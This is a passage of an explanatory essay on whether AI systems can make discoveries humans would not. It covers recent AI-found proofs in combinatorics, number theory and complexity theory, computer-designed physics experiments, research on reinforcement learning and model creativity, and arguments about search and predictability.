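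With the best spacing, Erdős's grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so for very large n the grid has fewer than n^1.001 pairs. Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed exponent above 1, every arrangement has fewer than n^(that exponent) pairs once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was about n^(4/3), which was too weak to settle the conjecture. Most experts believed it, partly because mathematicians had proved it for most other ways of measuring distance.

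In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved it. The company had given a collection of Erdős's problems to a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics.

The disproof starts from Erdős's own grid. Number theorists can treat the point a steps across and b steps up as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system, the ordinary prime 5 splits into two factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from zero. Primes that split this way produce the unit distances, and Erdős got more unit distances by using more primes.

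OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A simple example of a different system is the set of numbers a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers. These numbers lie arbitrarily close together on a line. But each has a partner, a − b√2, and if we plot every number against its partner, the points form a regular grid in two dimensions. In larger number systems, each number has more partners, so the points form grids in more dimensions.

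The construction takes all the grid points inside a box in f dimensions and keeps one coordinate of each. Each coordinate is a number like a + bi, so it fixes a position on a flat surface. Some numbers in the system have size exactly one in every coordinate. Adding such a number to a point moves it one unit on the surface and one unit in each of the other coordinates, so the new point is often still inside the box. Adding one such number to every point can therefore produce a huge number of pairs at distance one.

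The supply of these numbers grows quickly. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof that uses the prime 101, which splits into f pairs of factors. Each pair offers a separate choice, and the choices multiply. Suppose the box contains n = 1,000^f points, each with 2^f neighbours on average. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours on average, and the number of pairs of neighbours grows like n^1.1. Adding dimensions increases n without lowering the exponent, which Erdős thought impossible.

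This works only if the grids don't become too sparse as f increases. Number theorists already knew of infinite sequences of number systems, called class field towers, that meet this condition.

In the shorter proof the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. Any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture, so Alon and colleagues chose values that only just work. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the group, has since raised the exponent to 1.014. At that exponent, it takes about 3 × 10^21 points for the number of pairs to reach twice the number of points, whereas the smaller exponent would require a number of points with about 5 × 10^36 digits. Small experiments would also have been discouraging. Understanding AI shows a similar arrangement of 1,345 points with 5,916 pairs, fewer than the 7,632 pairs in a square grid of 1,296 points.

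### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet to make this discovery. They would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős had often said he believed, think it worth extending his grid to other number systems, and know enough about class field towers to see that existing theorems could finish the proof. If one in ten mathematicians met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

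Sawin explains why the third condition was so demanding. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it, but this gives the same growth rate as the original grid, whichever system one chooses. Someone who tried a few systems would therefore see no sign that the choice mattered and no reason to try an endless sequence of them.

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had looked for a counterexample using number systems whose dimension stayed below a fixed limit. He thought of letting the dimension grow, but found the prospect "very scary" because such calculations take a long time and often fail. He worked on the problem only briefly. By the grades used here, the main idea was therefore dismissed rather than unthought-of, at least by one person well placed to use it. Tsimerman also warns that people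 are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another commentator, believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had brought them together a month earlier and asked for one, but she adds that nobody had any particular reason to do this. Her claim is hard to test now, and the request itself would have been a large clue.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

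Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggests a way to measure how much a clue like this is worth. He and his colleagues at Cambridge treat the difficulty of a proof as the length of the shortest set of hints from which experts could rebuild it. They count the length in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. An expert with no hints could still try every possible set of k bits, so Gowers proposes a total difficulty of roughly

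2^k + t

where t is the time it takes to rebuild the proof once the expert has the right hints. Ten bits allow 1,024 sets of hints, and 40 bits allow more than a trillion.

The more surprising a hint is, the more bits it is worth. "Look for a counterexample" is worth one bit if experts think the conjecture is as likely to be false as true. If they think there is only one chance in 32 that it is false, the hint is worth five bits, because 2^5 = 32. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

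In this case the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise Erdős's grid. Gowers thinks these two would get a suitable expert much of the way to the result. Sawin suggested a third, to use number systems of growing dimension while keeping the primes small. The full list may be longer, but Gowers guesses it is still fairly short. He expects the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related Erdős problem to be quite a bit longer, because that proof needed several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He admits that he is speculating, and the measure also depends on which experts receive the hints.

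Some evidence suggests that he is right about the unit distance problem. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan got GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. OpenAI's internal model needed no hint, but it succeeded only about half the time even with the most computing power the company tested.

Other systems have reached the result too. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) ran a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with internet access disabled. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central design. The researchers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew the problem was worth the effort. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos can also solve it,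 often by a different route.

People can also make this kind of discovery. *Humans Solve Erdos Problem* describes how mathematicians disproved the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. Most experts had believed that conjecture too, and the disproof also used algebraic number theory, which is not a standard tool for such problems. The ideas needed for the disproof already existed, but the right combination was hard to find.

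### Problem 1196

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave another of Erdős's problems to GPT-5.4 Pro. The model produced a proof from a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

The problem is about *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. A set's score is the sum of 1/(n log n) for every number n in it, which is about 0.16 for this example. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in a primitive set is very large, the score can be at most slightly above 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved an upper bound of about 1.399.

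*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Tao, 2026) explains the new method, which starts with a large number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen factor until it reaches 1. Every number in the resulting chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can include at most one member of any primitive set. The probabilities that the chain includes each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If the chain includes each number n with a probability of at least 1/(n log n), the set's total score is also at most 1.

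Earlier work had, in effect, always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. That method favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, and in its simplest form the argument gives a limit of about 1.78. The AI's proof amounts to choosing the factor at random, with weights from a standard formula, the von Mangoldt function. From 12, the chain then has a 44% chance of moving to 4 and a 28% chance each of moving to 6 or 3. This removes the bias and lowers the limit to 1.

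Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". This looks like the kind of shared blind spot that copying produces. Number theorists knew the formula well, but none had thought of applying it to this type of question.

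Experts could judge the idea once they had seen it, although Lichtman says that the raw proof was poorly written and an expert had to work out what it meant. Tao, Lichtman, Price and others then used the method to settle three more conjectures and find shorter proofs of two known theorems. Lichtman compares the find to a chess opening that human taste and convention had hidden, while Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto calls it "reasonably interesting" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*).

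### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists also had a widely shared belief about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to find out whether any of the 2^n possible settings satisfies every rule. Methods faster than checking every setting have existed for decades, but their running times still grew like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid this growth, a conjecture that became known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on it, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

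On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their AI had refuted the hypothesis. GeekWeek reports that the two companies' models had both found almost identical proofs on 16 October. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives the new running time as at most 2^(cn/√log n) for puzzles with n switches and a proportional number of rules. The divisor √log n grows very slowly, doubling only when log n quadruples, for instance when the number of switches rises from a thousand to a trillion.

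The old hypothesis was therefore only narrowly wrong. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 could serve many of the same purposes. The weaker hypothesis rules out, for example, any method whose exponent grows only like n^0.99, and the new algorithm is far slower than that when n is large.

Some people already suspected the answer, so it was not beyond human imagination. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and said in an interview published by The Standard (2026) that he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, which he thinks is often more valuable than the solution.

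It is harder to judge how far the method was from what people would have found. Before the end of October, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) had reduced the puzzle size at which Anthropic's method would start to beat older ones. By November, Strassle and Subercaseaux had extended the result from 3-SAT to a whole class of theoretical computers that can guess. In Gowers's terms, this follow-up work suggests that t was fairly small, since experts who had the idea could soon build on it. It reveals little about k, because people who build on a finished proof already have all the hints. The coincidence of dates could mean that the idea was easy for any sufficiently strong model to find, or that the two models had learned similar habits from similar training data.

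### When the AI has to prove something

A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, just as one fast algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Gowers first misheard the news about the unit distance conjecture and thought the model had proved it. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky.

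The *Unique Games Conjecture* tests whether AI is limited to results of that kind. It concerns long lists of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, with arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The conjecture states that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is at least as hard as 3-SAT and many similar problems. Proving this means ruling out any fast method, under standard assumptions, so a single lucky example would not be enough.

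In early October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a conjecture that Dana Moshkovitz had worked on since about 2009. Moshkovitz spent most of the following weeks trying to understand it with other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. In a talk abstract on Planet Musings (2026), Moshkovitz identifies the main innovation as a new *code*, a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors. The proof fits the earlier pattern less well because it needed a new construction and experts took weeks to follow it. But they could still explain it in terms of ideas they knew, so it was recognisable. Gowers had predicted in May that AI would soon solve problems whose solutions did not look easy in hindsight.

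Other proofs seem to have depended more on technique or persistence. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once shrinks as the number of copies grows, but he could not prove that it shrinks exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that an AI proof of the stronger result starts where his paper stopped and uses further techniques to overcome the limits of his strategy. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem an AI had solved says that the proof continued to an extreme extent, past the point where most people would have looked for something simpler.

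### Experiments designed by computer

A physical design can work even if nobody understands it, so it can be further from human ideas than a proof, which people must be able to follow. The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna described an early case in *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments* (2016). They wanted to produce certain *entangled* states of light, in which measurements on separate photons (particles of light) are linked in ways that ordinary physics can't explain. They could write these states down but didn't know how to make them.

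Their program, Melvin, had a virtual toolbox of ordinary laboratory parts, such as mirrors, crystals and beam splitters. It combined parts at random, calculated the resulting state of light and compared it with the target. It simplified useful arrangements and added each one to the toolbox as a single part for later searches. One of its designs entangled three photons in a more complex way than anyone had managed before, and experimenters later produced a state of this kind.

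Dharna and colleagues write that researchers at first dismissed some computer-designed experiments as impossible. They cite Krenn's follow-up paper, *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2017), which describes a technique his team discovered by studying a program's output. The technique lines up the paths of photons from different crystals so that nothing can reveal which crystal they came from. This creates entanglement even when the original photon pairs are not entangled. Leonard Mandel's group had demonstrated a closely related effect in 1991, but physicists had not used it for this purpose.

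This is one of the best candidates for an unrecognisable design, because experts who saw the arrangement still thought it wouldn't work. However, as with Move 37, the only evidence is experts' first reaction. Ordinary quantum theory was enough to explain the design, though it was hard to foresee what the familiar parts would do together.

Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari applied a similar approach to gravitational-wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). These detectors send laser light along arms several kilometres long and measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths as a wave passes. The program started with an oversized layout full of mirrors and lasers, then gradually adjusted properties such as how much light each mirror reflected. Reducing a mirror's reflectivity to zero removes it, so these adjustments also let the program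 search through different layouts. In simulations, the best designs could observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best existing designs can, by seeing about 3.7 times as far.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.* (2025) reports that one design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. Adhikari's team needed months to understand why this helped. They concluded that the design probably relied on a method for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari said he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

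### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three levels of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). The first is combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a baker does by putting curry in a croissant. The second is exploring what an existing set of rules allows, for instance by trying every possible baking time. The third is changing the rules themselves, which makes possible ideas that used to make no sense. The baker might invent a bread that sets without heat.

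The AI's work on Problem 1196 was mostly combination, because it applied a known formula to a question where nobody had used it. Melvin and the detector program explored possible designs using parts and physical laws that their designers had specified in advance. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture combined geometry with number theory and then explored number systems of increasing dimension.

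Mathematicians and journalists disagree about whether the disproof also departed from existing methods. Understanding AI argues that the model applied existing ideas cleverly but did not invent a new technique. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who contributed to the commentary by Alon and colleagues, says that the proof "changes this paradigm quite a bit", because it fixes the primes and varies the number system instead of doing the reverse. He credits the model with original and ingenious ideas but also calls the proof very "human".

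Part of the disagreement is about Boden's third level. Geraint Wiggins, a researcher in computational creativity, argued in 2006 that changing the rules is itself exploration, in a larger space of possible sets of rules. On this view, the answer depends on whose rules we mean. Mathematicians had stayed within one number system out of habit, though no axiom required it, and the model found the proof by going outside that system while following all the usual rules of logic. Melvin also stayed within the rules its programmers had given it, but one of its results was a technique that physicists had not thought possible.

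A new theory that changed the questions mathematicians ask would be a clearer example of the third level. Problem 1196 may lead to one. Tao describes an emerging theory that treats a whole number as developing over time by gaining and losing prime factors. People developed this theory after the AI's proof, with some help from AI, while working out why the proof succeeded.

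## Can a model trained on human writing go beyond it?

The AI models that settled these mathematical problems first learned to predict human writing. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so human habits didn't limit it. It is less obvious how a model that starts by copying people could come up with an idea nobody has had.

### Why prediction favours familiar answers

In the first stage of training, a language model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The lower the probability it gave to the word the author wrote, the larger the penalty. Suppose 1,000 baking books discuss when to open the oven, and 990 advise waiting ten minutes while 10 advise opening it sooner. The model minimizes its average penalty by giving the early opening a probability of 1%. This is true even if opening the oven early makes better bread, because the penalty depends only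 on the text of the books. A technique that appears in none of the books will get a probability close to zero.

Training on human writing doesn't limit a model to what an average person would write. To predict a physics paper, it has to continue the text as a physicist would. It may even learn facts that no author stated. For example, learning how heat moves through dough could help it predict the baking time in a new recipe. But its most likely answer to a question is still one that a person might have given.

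One way a model can go beyond human writing is by combining ideas that no one person knows all of. A thousand specialities make 499,500 pairs, and many of those pairs probably have no expert in both, but a model can be trained on writing about every speciality. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, needed both geometry and advanced number theory.

Another way is to sample many answers and keep the ones that pass a check. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. This is useful only if something, such as a program that verifies proofs, can tell the few correct answers from the wrong ones.

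Developers can also use reinforcement learning on results. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A common method scores each answer by

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores +2.65 and the others score −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

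### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. It uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k tries. Suppose a base model, one that has not yet had reinforcement learning, solves each of ten problems in 5% of its tries, and after training it always solves six and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 would rise from 5% to 60%, but its pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 60%.

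Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematics problems:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems, base model | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| Training problems, after reinforcement learning | 42.5% | 64.3% |
| New problems, base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| New problems, after reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 63.9% |

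The trained model was more than four times as likely as the base model to solve a training problem on the first try, but with 256 tries it solved slightly fewer. On a set of 30 competition problems, the same base model solved 23 when given many tries. A different trained version of it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models quicker to reach answers they could already reach, but had not given them new ways to reason.

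Some of the base model's successes may have been luck, since a faulty argument can end in the right number. The team checked the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand and found at least one correct argument for most of them. But one of the two solutions that the paper prints as correct gets the right answer only because two addition errors of 100 cancel out. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the results on coding problems, which showed the same overall pattern, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

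Yue and colleagues suggest that the starting point limits the models. Almost every random string of words is nonsense, so a language model could not learn from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did. It needs human text to produce any correct answers, but it then mostly explores answers that resemble that text.

How much this result matters depends on what "already reach" means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given enough tries, even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion tries, which is too many to run. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. Training has only made existing steps more likely, but the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't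 solve in practice before.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, produced a similar effect with an artificial puzzle. They trained a small model from scratch to shorten strings of letters one rule at a time, for instance by replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning on strings that needed more steps than the model's answer limit allowed, rewarding it only for ending with the right letter. The model began to use valid shortcuts absent from its earlier training, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one step. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved none of 32 puzzles on the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each. Afterwards, it could solve puzzles at these levels within 16 tries.

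The same team then taught an existing language model to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, again within 16 tries. It also correctly used a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and the training had never required. The length limit exaggerates the change, because the original model might have solved many of these circuits with longer answers. The model gained faster procedures built from steps it already knew, much as mathematicians turn a long argument into a lemma they can reuse.

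Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means, attributing the fall to overtraining. A model that solves a problem in one of eight tries is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does narrow the range of answers the model gives, which can make it fail other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

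Chen and colleagues therefore focused training on problems the model rarely or never solved. When all eight of its answers to a problem were wrong, their method made those answers less likely, which left more probability for untried ones. The trained model's pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four tests. The gain was at most 0.4 percentage points on three tests and three problems out of 30 on the fourth.

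A 2025 study called ProRL continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the extra training kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but progress levelled off on others.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they chose 20 problems that a model solved only after dozens of tries or not at all, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the teacher supplied the missing ideas, so this is better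 evidence that models can learn new methods than that they can discover them.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. The researchers found that reinforcement learning usually changes a language model very little, so it mostly improves what the model already does well. Hard problems force larger changes and extend what the model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. These losses can hide the gains in subjects the model knows well, but it has little to forget in unfamiliar ones.

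They also tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A network that had first seen some digits far more often than others lost coverage during reinforcement learning, while a network that started from random values did not.

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results suggest that Yue and colleagues measured a real effect of the usual training recipe, but not a fixed limit on reinforcement learning.

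### Ideas without an answer key

A program can check a calculation, but people usually have to judge a research proposal. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in language technology wrote ideas and reviewed them alongside AI-generated ones, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the human ones.

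In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the experts', spending about 100 hours on each. Before the work began, reviewers had given the AI's ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards, the average for the AI's ideas fell to 4.1, while the average for the human ideas was still 4.8. The novelty score for the AI's ideas also fell, from 5.8 to 4.7, while the score for the human ideas stayed at 4.9.

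When each idea is counted once, the final differences between the two groups could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the scores of the AI's ideas fell more, but not that those ideas ended up worse. It also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

Ideas from newer models also make good first impressions. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste and a deliberately odd one about singing in the shower. Five people rated the ideas without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI teams' ideas averaged 0.53 for novelty and the human teams' ideas 0.31. Usefulness was about the same, at 0.58 for the AI teams and 0.57 for the human teams.

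The best AI idea also beat the best human one, but the AI teams had 13 times as many chances. The AI teams were still ahead on a fairer comparison, the score that only the top 5% of each group exceeded. However, nobody carried out the ideas. In one highly rated conversation about plastic waste, the agents moved from financial incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms. A proposal like that could easily seem original in a short description but prove less useful in practice.

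Rating ideas one at a time also hides how often models repeat one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical.

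In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will always look somewhat alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for strong similarity. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When they repeated the question about time with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the models also gave dozens of rarer comparisons.

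Neither study included people's answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that compared people's and models' answers on standard creativity tests. The models' answers resembled one another considerably more than the people's did. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers from models by changing the request. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that changing the request made individual ideas more novel, but that models from different companies still converged on similar ones.

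If most models give the same answer, consulting several of them adds few independent attempts, just as Go players who copy one another make fewer independent choices. Rare answers are more valuable for discovery, but somebody has to recognise the good ones.

Models also seem to rely heavily on combining existing research when they propose ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and gave nine models summaries of the earlier work behind each one. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. The comparison may overstate the difference, because only the human ideas had to survive experiments and peer review.

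### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems must learn from their own experience to go beyond what people know. Human writing can't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has run. A system that acts, observes what happens and adjusts can produce new data, and as it improves it can reach situations that no person has recorded. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver describes self-play as a creative process because the program makes a tiny discovery, adopts it and builds on it, millions of times.

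Yue and colleagues think models might get past the limit they found by learning from repeated attempts at a problem. The models they tested gave one answer and learned only whether it was right. An agent that can try something, see the result and revise its approach might reach solutions that its original training made very unlikely. But an agent can learn quickly this way only where trials are easy to run and the outcome is clear, which is true of Go but rarely of medicine.

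Roberta Raileanu, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies open-ended learning, also thinks feedback is the main obstacle. In a talk reported in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), she said that AI research agents improve quickly at first and then stall, while human experts working on the same problems keep improving. The agents are good at varying and combining known methods but weak at conceptual leaps.

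Raileanu argues that rewarding progress towards a fixed goal can rule out the steps that lead to a breakthrough. Nobody in the 1800s could have reached the personal computer by building a bigger abacus. Early computers needed the vacuum tube, which engineers had developed to amplify radio signals. A system scored only on calculating power would have received no reward for working on radios.

Her remedy is to keep many different candidate ideas and reward them for being new and interesting as well as for performing well. Nobody has a good way to measure how interesting an idea is, so for now she suggests letting a language model judge what people would find interesting. That could bring back the original problem, because a judge trained on human writing may undervalue an idea that no human would have liked.

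The mathematical results of late 2026 have made the general claim that AI stalls where human researchers keep making progress out of date. For example, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture succeeded where people had been stuck for years, and it required more than a lucky search. The models behind these proofs started from human text, so it is no longer plausible that starting there prevents a system from discovering anything new.

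Yue and colleagues' measurements are still valid for the models they tested, but are now a poor basis for predicting what larger models can do. We can't tell from the new proofs whether reinforcement learning taught the models the ideas they needed or only made them more likely to use ideas they could already produce. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problems to the versions of the models from before reinforcement learning and allow a very large number of tries.

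The proofs are also weak evidence about the gap that Si and colleagues found, because a proof can be checked without 100 hours of experiments. They are not evidence on Raileanu's point about choosing what to work on either, because people had already posed all of these problems.

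## Would a general AI propose actions that humans would never consider?

The discoveries described so far came from systems applied to a single game, archive or theorem. Some writers predict that a general AI would surprise people in the same way when planning a city's transport or a patient's treatment. Hardly any such plans have been recorded yet, so the prediction depends on an argument about search.

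### The argument from search

The argument has four premises:

1. Most real fields are *rich domains*, too large to search fully and too poorly known to rule out surprising options.
2. People have examined only a small part of each field, and they have mostly looked in the same places.
3. A general AI that searches better than people would examine more options, or different ones.
4. Some of the options that people have not examined are better than any that they have.

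If all four are true, some of the best actions that the system found would be ones that nobody had thought of.

Even an ordinary field can be rich. A school class with 30 lessons a week and eight subjects has more than 10^27 possible timetables, and nobody can calculate from a timetable how much the pupils will learn. Noughts and crosses, by contrast, has only 5,478 positions. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital was a reference website, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.

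Go provides good evidence that people consider the same options, since four centuries of game records contain only a small share of the possible openings. Few other fields have such complete records.

Searching better takes more than a faster computer. If each step of a plan has ten options, a 30-step plan has 10^30 versions, and a system that can check a million times as many plans as people can will search only six steps deeper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in nearly every field, including chess. Progress comes from better guesses about where to look. A model that learned its guesses from human writing may look where people look, which would explain why different language models give such similar answers. But a system can also surprise people by searching an unfamiliar part of the space of possible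 plans, and Arbital adds that it could do this while being less capable than people overall.

The chance that a better option remains depends on how people chose the ones they have examined. Suppose a field has a million options and people have examined 1,000. If they chose at random, there is a 99.9% chance that the best option is among the ones they haven't examined. But experience guides people's choices. If each option they examine is 1,000 times as likely to be the best as each one they pass over, the chance falls to about 50%.

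The best option that humans would never consider may also be only slightly better than the best one they would. If the true values of the options follow a bell curve, the best of a million random options is on average only 1.62 standard deviations better than the best of 1,000. A gain of that size may matter a great deal in medicine but very little in timetabling.

If there were no better options to find, the argument would show only that a machine can be original, which is easy. A program that picked school timetables at random would propose a new one almost every time, but most would be terrible.

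### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer would have to be as intelligent as such a character to work out everything the character would do.

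Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a field too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have played just as well by making the same moves.

The principle rules out only complete prediction. AlphaGo's first network predicted 57% of expert Go players' moves. At that rate, if each prediction is independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is about one in six billion. People can also fail to predict a move that they have considered. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and Kasparov could have listed them all without knowing which one the program would choose. Medicine and politics have no list of legal moves, so an action that people fail to predict there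 may be one that never occurred to them.

People can still predict that the better player will win. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would choose ones that led towards positions it rated as good for itself. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each program's next move, but should bet on Deep Blue to win and on RandomBlue to lose.

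The spectator's reaction to a surprising move should also depend on the player. A move that seemed unlikely is probably good for a reason the spectator missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. The spectator should therefore base trust in a surprising move on what they know about the player, such as how it chooses moves or how often it has won. A general AI that recommended a new banking law might have no record of successful banking laws, in which case a surprising recommendation could be either a good idea or a blunder.

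### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, which he calls *strong cognitive uncontainability*. It applies to an agent that knows facts people don't and can use them to form plans that people would not recognise in advance as successful.

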